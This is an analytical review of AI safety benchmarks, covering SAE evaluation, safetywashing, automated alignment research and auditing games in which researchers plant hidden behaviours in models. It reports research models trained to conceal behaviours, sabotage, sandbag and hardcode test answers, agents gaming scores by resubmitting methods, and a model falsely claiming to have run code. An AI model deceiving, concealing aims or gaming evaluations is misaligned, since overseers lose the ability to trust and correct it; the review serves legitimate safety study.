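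SCR is harder to judge. Its correlation of 0.65 at N = 10 is respectable, but Chanin also tested it on a perfect SAE, with one latent for each of the first 4,096 true features, active at exactly the right times and strengths. This SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones, so a developer who kept choosing the SAE with the higher SCR score could reject a perfect one. Chanin doesn't explain the low score, but one possibility is that the perfect SAE keeps an unwanted feature in a single latent, so switching off ten latents also removes several features that the classifier needs.

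Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation with recovery ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 on modified versions of the artificial data. Each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, so I give them much less weight than the result for the perfect SAE.

### What SAE developers can conclude

The audit has several limits, most of which Chanin acknowledges. He tracked scores during training on only one language model, and he trained each of the four very different SAEs only once. He trained each of the similar variants three times, the minimum for estimating how much each source contributes to the variation in scores, and they may not have finished improving when he stopped. The artificial data were built on the assumption that features are directions, which may not be true of every concept in a real model. Chanin also co-created both SAEBench and the artificial data, so an independent check would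 be valuable.

He could not test automated interpretability or RAVEL against known features, because artificial features have no meaning that can be put into words. The 113 datasets in sae-probes can't be used with artificial data either, so the evidence that sae-probes tracks quality comes from sparse probing, a closely related metric.

The sae-probes metric also can't detect damage to an SAE's decoder, because it uses only the encoder. In another check, Chanin shuffled the directions in a real SAE's decoder, so that each latent contributed the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881. Sparse probing and automated interpretability didn't detect the damage either, but RAVEL's combined score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero. A developer who follows Chanin's advice to stop using SCR and TPP will need RAVEL or a reconstruction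 measure to check the decoder.

People who already accept SAE quality as the goal should ignore small differences on TPP and should not use SCR with large values of N. They have some reason to trust the benchmark when it compares very different designs, especially if several metrics agree. For small changes to one design, they should train each variant several times and give most weight to sae-probes and a measure that tests the decoder. Much of the earlier evidence for small improvements, if it came from single runs, is probably too weak to show which variant was better.

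The case for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker without SCR and TPP, but they still led on absorption, RAVEL and the recovery of known features. However, the audit didn't test the absorption metric.

Developers should also say which version of the benchmark they used. According to the package's page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the code will keep changing, and a separate fixed version reproduces the paper's results. Adding sae-probes has already changed which scores a developer can report.

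Chanin suggests adding more datasets, making the classifiers inside the metrics more reliable, and replacing random samples of latents with reproducible selections. These changes could reduce the noise, but careful comparisons would still take a lot of computing time. Training his 16 SAEs took about 84 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and scoring them throughout training took another 500 to 650 hours.

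## Whether higher benchmark scores are progress in alignment

A higher benchmark score is progress in alignment only if it reflects a better tool, the tool helps people succeed at a safety task, and that success lowers the risk from AI systems. Each step can fail separately, and each requires different evidence. Someone who doubts that better SAEs make AI systems safer would have little reason to count a higher SAEBench score as progress in alignment, even if the benchmark were perfectly reliable.

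| Step | How it can fail | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| From score to better tool | A tool that has learned little scores almost as well | Comparisons with partly random tools |
| From better tool to success on a safety task | A simpler method does the task as well | Comparisons with simple methods on the same task |
| From success to lower risk | The improvement would have come anyway, or does not carry over to real use | Correlations with general capability, tests on new tasks and larger models |

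Suppose two people see the same rise in an SAE's score. Both think there is a 60% chance that it reflects a better SAE and, if so, a 50% chance that the better SAE will help with some safety task. One thinks success at that task has a 50% chance of lowering risk, while the other says 2%. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance that all three steps hold, which is 15% for the first person and 0.6% for the second. If a higher score always meant a better SAE, these chances would rise only to 25% and 1%. The second person needs evidence about whether success at the task lowers risk, which a better SAE benchmark can't provide.

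### Partly random SAEs

If a high score reflects what an SAE has learned, an SAE that can't learn much should score badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training SAEs with one part held at or near random values:

- with a frozen decoder, each latent's direction stays at a random starting point and only the encoder learns;
- with a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random pattern, and training can change only its threshold and the decoder;
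- with a soft-frozen decoder, each latent's direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

The partly random SAEs scored close to fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (SAEBench's RAVEL test). On reconstruction, they scored 0.79 against 0.85.

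Most of these figures appear to come from the soft-frozen SAEs, which are less random than they sound. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero. A latent that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training has clearly had room to turn the latent towards the feature, though 0.6 isn't a close match.

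The fully frozen SAEs did worse on two of the measures. They scored 0.58 and 0.60 on reconstruction and between 0.57 and 0.63 on causal editing, so both measures do respond to learning. The sparse probing results are more worrying. With 225 active latents, the frozen-decoder SAE matched the trained one at 0.70, which is unsurprising because sparse probing uses only the encoder. But the frozen-encoder SAE, whose latents respond to random patterns, still scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50, so it kept three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

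An earlier test randomised the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs trained on models with random weights often got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those from trained models. A random model's activations still depend on the words it receives, so a latent can respond reliably to one word and be easy to describe even though the model has learned nothing.

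Korznikov and colleagues say their results are a criticism of the metrics rather than a judgment of SAEs. Their test with known features also conflicts with SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka SAEs did best. When some features were much rarer than others, the TopK design recovered 43% of the features, while Matryoshka and two other designs recovered only 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the data. The data in their test have one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one for every 23 in SynthSAEBench, and lack the hierarchy that suits Matryoshka SAEs. Which design looks best therefore depends on which artificial data more closely resemble a real model, which nobody knows yet.

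### Interpretability and steering

Even if an interpretability score measures how easily people can understand an SAE's latents, it may be a poor guide to what they can do with the SAE. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They used SAEBench to score interpretability and AxBench to score steering.

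They used one latent's direction as a steering vector while the model answered an instruction. A judge model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the intended concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F):

steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, slightly below their ordinary average of 1.67. A zero on any of the three makes the score zero, so a model that answers every question with the word "cake" scores zero even if it is rated highly for including the concept.

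Across the 4,005 pairs formed by the 90 sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Kendall's rank coefficient between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. This coefficient is roughly the share of pairs that the two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ties aside, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among SAEs of similar sparsity, the average coefficient fell to 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero, so some of the overall link may exist because sparser SAEs do better on both scores.

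Wang and colleagues then chose latents by how much boosting them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next words. This raised steering scores by 52.5% on average over the best previous selection method, and the scores no longer correlated with interpretability. Choosing only good latents may have made the SAEs more alike, which would weaken any correlation. But a developer who wants to steer a model should spend more time choosing latents than looking for the most interpretable SAE.

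### Whether SAEs beat simpler methods

DeepMind's interpretability team tried using SAEs to recognise prompts from users who intend harm, a task closer to safety. In the 2025 post announcing their move away from SAE research, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe training classifiers on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals). The team then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks.

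An ordinary linear classifier, trained directly on the model's activations, had a 99.9% chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, even on unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers that used a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents were almost perfect on familiar prompts but did worse on unfamiliar ones.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the linear classifier presumably benefited from them too. The team looked at which SAE latents separated the two kinds of training prompt and noticed that only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. They then removed such clues. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods could find similar flaws in datasets. It also found that adding SAEs to a researcher's existing methods did not consistently improve results.

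The DeepMind team abandoned SAEs because of its own experiment, other groups' negative results on steering (from AxBench) and on removing dangerous knowledge, and known faults such as feature absorption. It argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods.

Sam Marks, who co-wrote SAEBench with DeepMind's Neel Nanda, objected in the comments that detecting harmful intent was a poor test of SAEs. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce classifiers that generalize better to new data. He also thought that losing to a simple non-interpretability method should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general, not of SAEs in particular. Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so the failure still counts against SAEs.

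Marks sees most of the value of interpretability in cases where researchers can't collect data that isolates the problem. For example, to correct a biased classifier like the one in SAEBench's SCR test, a person could read the SAE's latents and switch off the ones about gender, even if nobody had labelled the data by gender. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words also worked well here, which made the example less impressive. Another commenter thought that researchers could probably collect the data in practice if they put in enough effort. If so, SAEs would be useful in far fewer cases.

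The case for SAEs now rests mostly on their use in exploration. Even the DeepMind team expected them to remain useful for investigating puzzling behaviour and suggesting hypotheses, and saw some promise in audits for hidden behaviour. The later steering results from Wang, Hu and colleagues are encouraging, but the 52.5% gain is over another way of choosing SAE latents, not over a method without SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* sensibly argues that SAEs should be judged by measurable improvement on useful tasks, and that it is reasonable to keep working on better SAEs without believing that current ones are great.

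### Safety scores and general capability

Success on a safety task may not lower risk if the next, more capable model would have succeeded anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how often safety benchmark scores rise with general capability. Its title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety advances.

One study combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. It put the benchmarks on a common scale, then weighted them so that their sum varied as much as possible between models. The capability score captured 70.8% of the variation in the benchmark scores. The study then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark.

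| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 |
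| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's preferred answer less often | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Has less knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely tracked capability. Their 2024 figures describe models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, which developers have long since replaced, so they may not hold for current models.

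A high correlation doesn't make a benchmark worthless, as one of their own examples shows. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches what happens, has two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

A lower Brier score is better. For a model that always states the same confidence c and is right with probability p, the expected score is (p − c)² + p(1 − p). The first part measures calibration error, and the second mostly reflects accuracy. A weak model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A stronger model that is right 95% of the time but states 99% confidence scores 0.0016 + 0.0475 = 0.0491, which is much better even though the model is worse calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.955. The score can also improve through calibration alone. If someone trains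 the stronger model to state 95% confidence, its score improves to 0.0475 with no change in accuracy.

The Brier score is therefore misleading for comparing different models but useful for comparing training methods on one model. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that people will use it only for the second purpose. They say that earlier researchers proposed robustness measures that adjusted for capability, and that later work moved away from them.

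"Safetywashing" counts GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, as a scalable oversight benchmark, and reports a correlation of 0.78 between models' scores on it and their general capabilities. Those scores measure how well models answer the questions. In an oversight experiment, it is more useful to measure how much a method such as debate improves a judge's answers. That improvement could be large or small whatever the model's own score.

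Capability and safety scores may also be correlated across models because the companies with the most capable models spend more on safety training. If greater capability does make models more truthful, TruthfulQA can still help a customer choose a truthful model, though a high score wouldn't show that alignment research made the model truthful. Ren and colleagues conclude from such cases that safety researchers should work on problems that more capable models will still have.

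A low correlation does not guarantee quality either, since random scores would also have one. An agent can also look safe because it lacks the ability to act. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents that operate phones at moments when the next tap could do harm, such as on a payment page. AutoGLM 9B avoided the harmful action in 90.5% of cases, slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro at 89.6%. But AutoGLM took the safe action in only 19.0% of cases, compared with 62.0% for Gemini. In most of the other cases AutoGLM did nothing useful, and it could become more harmful by getting better at using a phone.

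Later work on the link with capability has had mixed results. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024–25 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its correlation with capability depended on how the same answers were scored. Models' average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, but their accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16.

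It can also depend on which models are included, since the second correlation was 0.85 for the first nine they tested. Ren and colleagues' 26 models make such a large change less likely but don't rule out a smaller one.

Ren and colleagues also suggested that scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics may be more closely correlated with capability than scores on tests of how it tends to behave. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of about 0.10 between model quality and safety, which fits this suggestion reasonably well.

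### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a paper from an Anthropic fellowship, describes an attempt to use benchmark scores to make models safer. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes per attempt and shared their results.

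Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score of 1 a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. Shares of 80%, 80% and 5% have an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only 32%. A method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

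According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across the ten failures. On all ten, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost all comparisons under Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. This is a good reason to distrust any alignment method whose only evidence is a higher score on one benchmark.

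For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting fresh agents from a human idea did not help them.

Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat the comparison between human researchers and agents as a direct contest. The researchers never saw a result or got a second try, while the agents' figure is the best score from roughly 150 methods, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero.

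Anthropic's most striking comparison is easy to misread. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while ideas from six human researchers closed 20% on average. Anthropic also says that the best automated method did 20% better than the best human one, which would mean the best human idea closed around 60–70% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a reported method, but a monitor that relies partly on reading the agents' reasoning might miss more careful cheating.

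Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 examples, the early version reached a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But the experiment aimed to raise the Petri score and also used that score to measure success. A model trained to do well on Petri can score close to the released one without being nearly as safe in general.

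The results should impress someone who worries about the ten failures as the benchmarks define them. For them, the main gaps are that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and that the capability check may have missed other damage. For instance, a model that had become too quick to refuse harmless requests could still pass a mathematics test.

Someone who worries about failures that no benchmark measures has less reason to be impressed by higher scores. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce convincing work with critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that the next model is safe. According to the paper, such errors are likely on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because benchmarks could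 check the results, so their success is little evidence of how well automated researchers would do on those harder tasks.

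## Auditing games with planted behaviours

Each benchmark in Chen and colleagues' experiment measured a failure that someone had already described. Developers also need to find failures that nobody has described yet, and it is hard to know how well they do this. If an audit of a new model finds nothing, the model may be fine, or the auditors may have missed something.

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to identify it. The first group knows what it planted, so it can check whether the investigators are right. The win rate is the share of attempts in which the investigators identify the behaviour correctly.

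### From human teams to auditing agents

The early auditing games had human players. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. In one, three of four teams detected a model's hidden objective, a form of reward hacking. In the other, investigators who could only exchange text with a set of models could not tell which were deliberately underperforming.

Three wins in four attempts is weak evidence about how well the teams' methods work. A standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying win rate runs from 19% to 99%. More attempts would narrow this interval, but a team that has learned the answer can't play again with the same model. The organisers would have to recruit new experts, or train a new model whose behaviour might be easier or harder to find. Testing a single tool would be even harder, because it would require many teams with the tool and many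 without.

AI agents don't have this problem, because each attempt can start with no memory of the last one. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, an agent played the same game as the four teams and won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so more attempts alone could explain much of the improvement.

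Anthropic found that agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person would not, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human auditor. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game it used for testing, which may have raised the agent's win rate despite the company's precautions.

### How AuditBench works

That game had only one hidden goal, so a tool might do well on it by luck. AuditBench has 14 behaviours. Some, such as always flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy.

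Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. They also trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two methods of training against confession gave 56 models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

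The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In every set-up it can chat with the model it is auditing, and in most it also gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it has to narrow its findings to ten guesses, and an AI judge decides whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The agent audits each model 16 times in each of 13 set-ups, which makes 896 runs per set-up and 11,648 in total.

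| What the agent could use | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the audited model continues plain text instead of replying in a chat. In user sampling, it writes what a user might say next. In prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the audited model's reply. The helper is a second AI model that writes up to 100 varied inputs at once and returns all the results. Honesty steering adds a steering vector meant to make the audited model more honest.

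User sampling helped the agent find a model's tendency to flatter Anthropic's staff. With chat alone, the agent rarely noticed this behaviour, because the agent had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. In user sampling, a helper asked the model to write users' messages, and the model invented users who said they were from Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies, and it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

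How the models were trained mattered about as much as the tools did. Averaged over the set-ups, the agent won 51.3% of runs on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% on models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

### How precise the win rates are

The result for one model in one set-up comes from only 16 runs. If the agent's true chance of winning is p, the standard error of its win rate over n independent runs is

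standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

which is 0.125 when p is 0.5 and n is 16. An agent that really wins half the time would usually score somewhere between 4 and 12 wins out of 16. The difference between two set-ups on the same model has a standard error of 0.125 × √2, or about 0.18, so a gap of less than about 35 percentage points could easily be chance.

The same formula gives a much smaller standard error for an average over all 56 models, 1.6 percentage points for chat alone (896 runs, 35.5% win rate), but it assumes that the runs are independent. Many of them resemble each other, because four models share each behaviour and some behaviours are much easier to find than others. With chat alone, the agent identified the models that care strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but those that defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

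In the extreme case, the agent would always find some behaviours and never find the others. The 896 runs would then give no more information than 14 runs, one for each behaviour, and the standard error would be 12.8 points. The real standard error is somewhere between 1.6 and 12.8 points. If the behaviours' true win rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, which seems plausible given the two examples above, the choice of behaviours alone gives a standard error of 30/√14, or about 8 points. The agent's average win rate on new behaviours of the same general kind could therefore be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. The 1.6-point figure is fine for conclusions about these 56 models alone. More runs would barely narrow the wider range. Adding behaviours would narrow it, but someone has to build and check a test model for each one.

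Comparisons between tools are safer, because every tool is tested on the same 56 models and an easy behaviour tends to raise all the scores together. The best tool's lead of 22.5 points over chat alone is therefore more convincing than either win rate by itself. Smaller leads can arise by chance. The activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Ignoring ties, a tool that made no difference would do at least that well about 40% of the time.

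All 56 models in AuditBench also share a base model, an investigator and a judge, so averaging their results cannot show how those results would change if any of the three were different.

### Why useful evidence may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigating agent. In one test, they gave a tool's output to a model that made ten guesses without investigating further. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the agent's win rate, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

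This is partly because agents often leave a tool unused. They never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, so even a version that always revealed the behaviour could have added wins in at most a third of those runs. The version with a helper reliably revealed certain behaviours planted through documents, while agents with the plain version found them only about 15% of the time.

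Other tools mislead the agent. Under honesty steering, models often admit to faults they don't have, and the agent uses its limited budget to investigate them. Petri's summaries helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. With the summaries, the agent recognised the models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but it recognised the animal welfare models in only 37, compared with 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents that read them used their questions to test ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Most of Petri's standard scenarios involve opportunities for sabotage, and few of AuditBench's behaviours resemble sabotage, so Petri's result of 30.9% may understate what it could do with better-matched scenarios.

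Agents also misinterpret good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. The SAE tool gave the agent features about the format of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries accurately described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

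A more capable investigator might make fewer of these mistakes, so the win rate measures the tool and the investigator together. If next year's agents win more often with the same tools, the improvement could reflect general capability rather than progress in auditing. Ren and colleagues found a similar problem with some safety benchmarks, whose scores tracked capability. Measuring progress in tools requires keeping the investigator fixed, but a fixed investigator may be too weak to benefit from a sophisticated tool.

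SAEs did help with one model, which expresses scepticism about AI regulation when someone brings up a specific law. The model had learned this from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. The SAE tool listed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear.

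If SAEs had made no difference, a gain this large would occur less than 1% of the time. But AuditBench compares 12 tools with chat alone on 56 models, and across those 672 comparisons chance could produce up to about five gains like this one. Luck is a less likely explanation here because the features relate sensibly to the agent's questions. A bigger concern is that this model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used while developing their tools, including when they decided how strictly to filter the SAE features. Three other tools also did better than SAEs on this model, with 14 or 15 wins out of 16. Overall, SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. The case is reasonable evidence that SAEs can guide an agent towards the planted behaviour, but not that they are a good choice of tool.

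### The mix of models and the number of guesses

AuditBench gives equal weight to its four types of model, and the results depend heavily on that choice. Text completion with a helper won 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two types that learned from documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have won about 31% on the models that learned from conversations. The overall rate would have been about 71% if three quarters of the models had learned from documents, and about 45% if one quarter had.

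For some tools, the mix even determines whether they appear to help. The next table shows the average effect, in percentage points compared with chat alone, of the five tools that read or alter a model's activations, such as SAEs and steering vectors.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Weaker training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
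| Conversations | Within 1 point of zero | −3.8 |

With equal weights, these effects average to almost exactly zero. A benchmark with only the weaker training would have shown that the tools help by about 3 points, and one with only the stronger training would have shown that they hurt by nearly 4. All 12 models used for developing tools had the weaker training, which may explain part of the difference. The average also depends on which tools it includes. Honesty steering lowered the average so much that the other four tools must have averaged roughly 3 points above chat alone.

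The right mix of test models depends on what future AI systems will be like. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best matches the difficulty of auditing those systems, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model. That is sensible, but anyone who reports a single win rate still has to choose how to weight each kind. A researcher who mainly fears models that conceal their aims might look only at the hardest type, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On those models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. By that researcher's standards, no tool in AuditBench has yet clearly helped, even though the best one won 58.0% of runs overall.

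The win rate also depends on the number of guesses, because a run counts as a win if any of its ten guesses is right. With chat alone, the agent wins 35.5% of the time. If it were allowed only one guess, it would keep that rate by always choosing the best of its ten. If it chose at random, and each winning run had exactly one right guess, it would win 3.6% of the time. Extra guesses also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge accepted one wrong guess in a hundred, nearly 10% of the runs without a right answer would count as wins.

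An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and win 71% of the time without examining any model, a higher win rate than the best tool's. The list is now public, and developers may train future investigators on text that includes it. Wiping an agent's memory between runs would not help, because the agent would have learned the answers in training. Auditing games for agents may therefore need new behaviours from time to time, as games for people do.

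AuditBench doesn't penalise wrong guesses, but in a real audit someone has to investigate each of them. All 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent knows there is one to find, so the win rate doesn't measure how often it would accuse a harmless model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and did not flag two harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so it provides little evidence about models that conceal their behaviour.

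### Faults that nobody planted

Auditors ultimately want to find faults that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of their models on a narrow set of examples to produce a specific behaviour, and they acknowledge that this may make the models easier to audit than models with accidental faults.

The best evidence for this concern comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models with narrow training, such as one that had learned false facts about baking cakes. For each model, they recorded its activations on 10,000 ordinary web texts before and after this training, and subtracted one set from the other. The texts had nothing to do with cakes, but when they translated the average difference over the first few tokens into words, the results for the cake model included "Culinary"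 and "masterful".

An agent that had these differences and could ask five questions identified at least the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the differences did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The relative gap was much larger for details. The first agent scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models, and the second did so on 1%.

Ordinary chat training left few traces or none, so a tool that relies on such traces could do well in an auditing game and fail on a real product. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces. When half of the data was unrelated, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad subject. But some models then learned the planted facts less well.

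This may partly explain why AuditBench's models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on conversations. All 40,000 documents were about the planted behaviour, while half of the conversations were ordinary. However, the models trained on documents were also more likely to confess, which would have made them easier to audit even without any traces in their activations.

Planting a behaviour can also make a model harder to audit. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tested 19 small models with harmless quirks using the logit lens, a tool that shows which words rank highest partway through a model's computation. The tool was better at revealing the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The 19 models share only three quirks, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. But when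 Wang and colleagues retrained 80 models from another collection with a different method, the logit lens again tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most.

Wang and colleagues include a table of what earlier projects measured, which lists AuditBench as measuring only the planted behaviour. The current version of AuditBench does report some checks for other damage. On average, three of its models kept 95.4% of the base model's ability to follow instructions, though they sometimes invented facts or went off on tangents. If narrow training leaves traces that help some tools and causes damage that hinders others, a tool's win rate on planted behaviours could be too high or too low, and the tools' ranking could change.

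AuditBench also contained a fault that nobody had planted. An error in the data for the stronger training had taught many of the models to finish their answer and then write the user's next message. An automated check found this in 2,240 of 11,060 transcripts, almost all of them from models with the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. The main result changed little, with the win rate for chat alone falling from about 37% in their March 2026 announcement to 35.5%. An agent that had reported this real fault instead of the planted one would have lost the game. The base model also has faults, so some of the guesses that count as wrong may be accurate.

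A few researchers have begun to test the same method on planted and natural faults. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, begin with a behaviour they suspect a model of having. They briefly train the model on blatant examples of it, while allowing only a small, random share of the trainable parameters to change. They expect a model that already has the tendency to need less of this training before it shows the behaviour openly. To measure this, they calculate

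recovered share = score after limited training / score after unrestricted training

where the score shows how strongly the model exhibits the behaviour.

The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the base model, although the examples did not exactly match the planted behaviours. These models were built on the smaller Qwen3-14B and were not the ones behind the win rates above. Kane and colleagues chose them based on how clearly each showed its planted behaviour compared with the base model. If some test models show their planted behaviours only faintly, investigators may lose some games because there was little to find.

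Kane and colleagues then tried two natural faults. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found some that trigger this, but none that make the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues let 5% of the trainable parameters change, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress in long conversations. It reached nearly its full level of distress when 15–25% of the parameters could change, while two models without the tendency stayed well below their own full levels.

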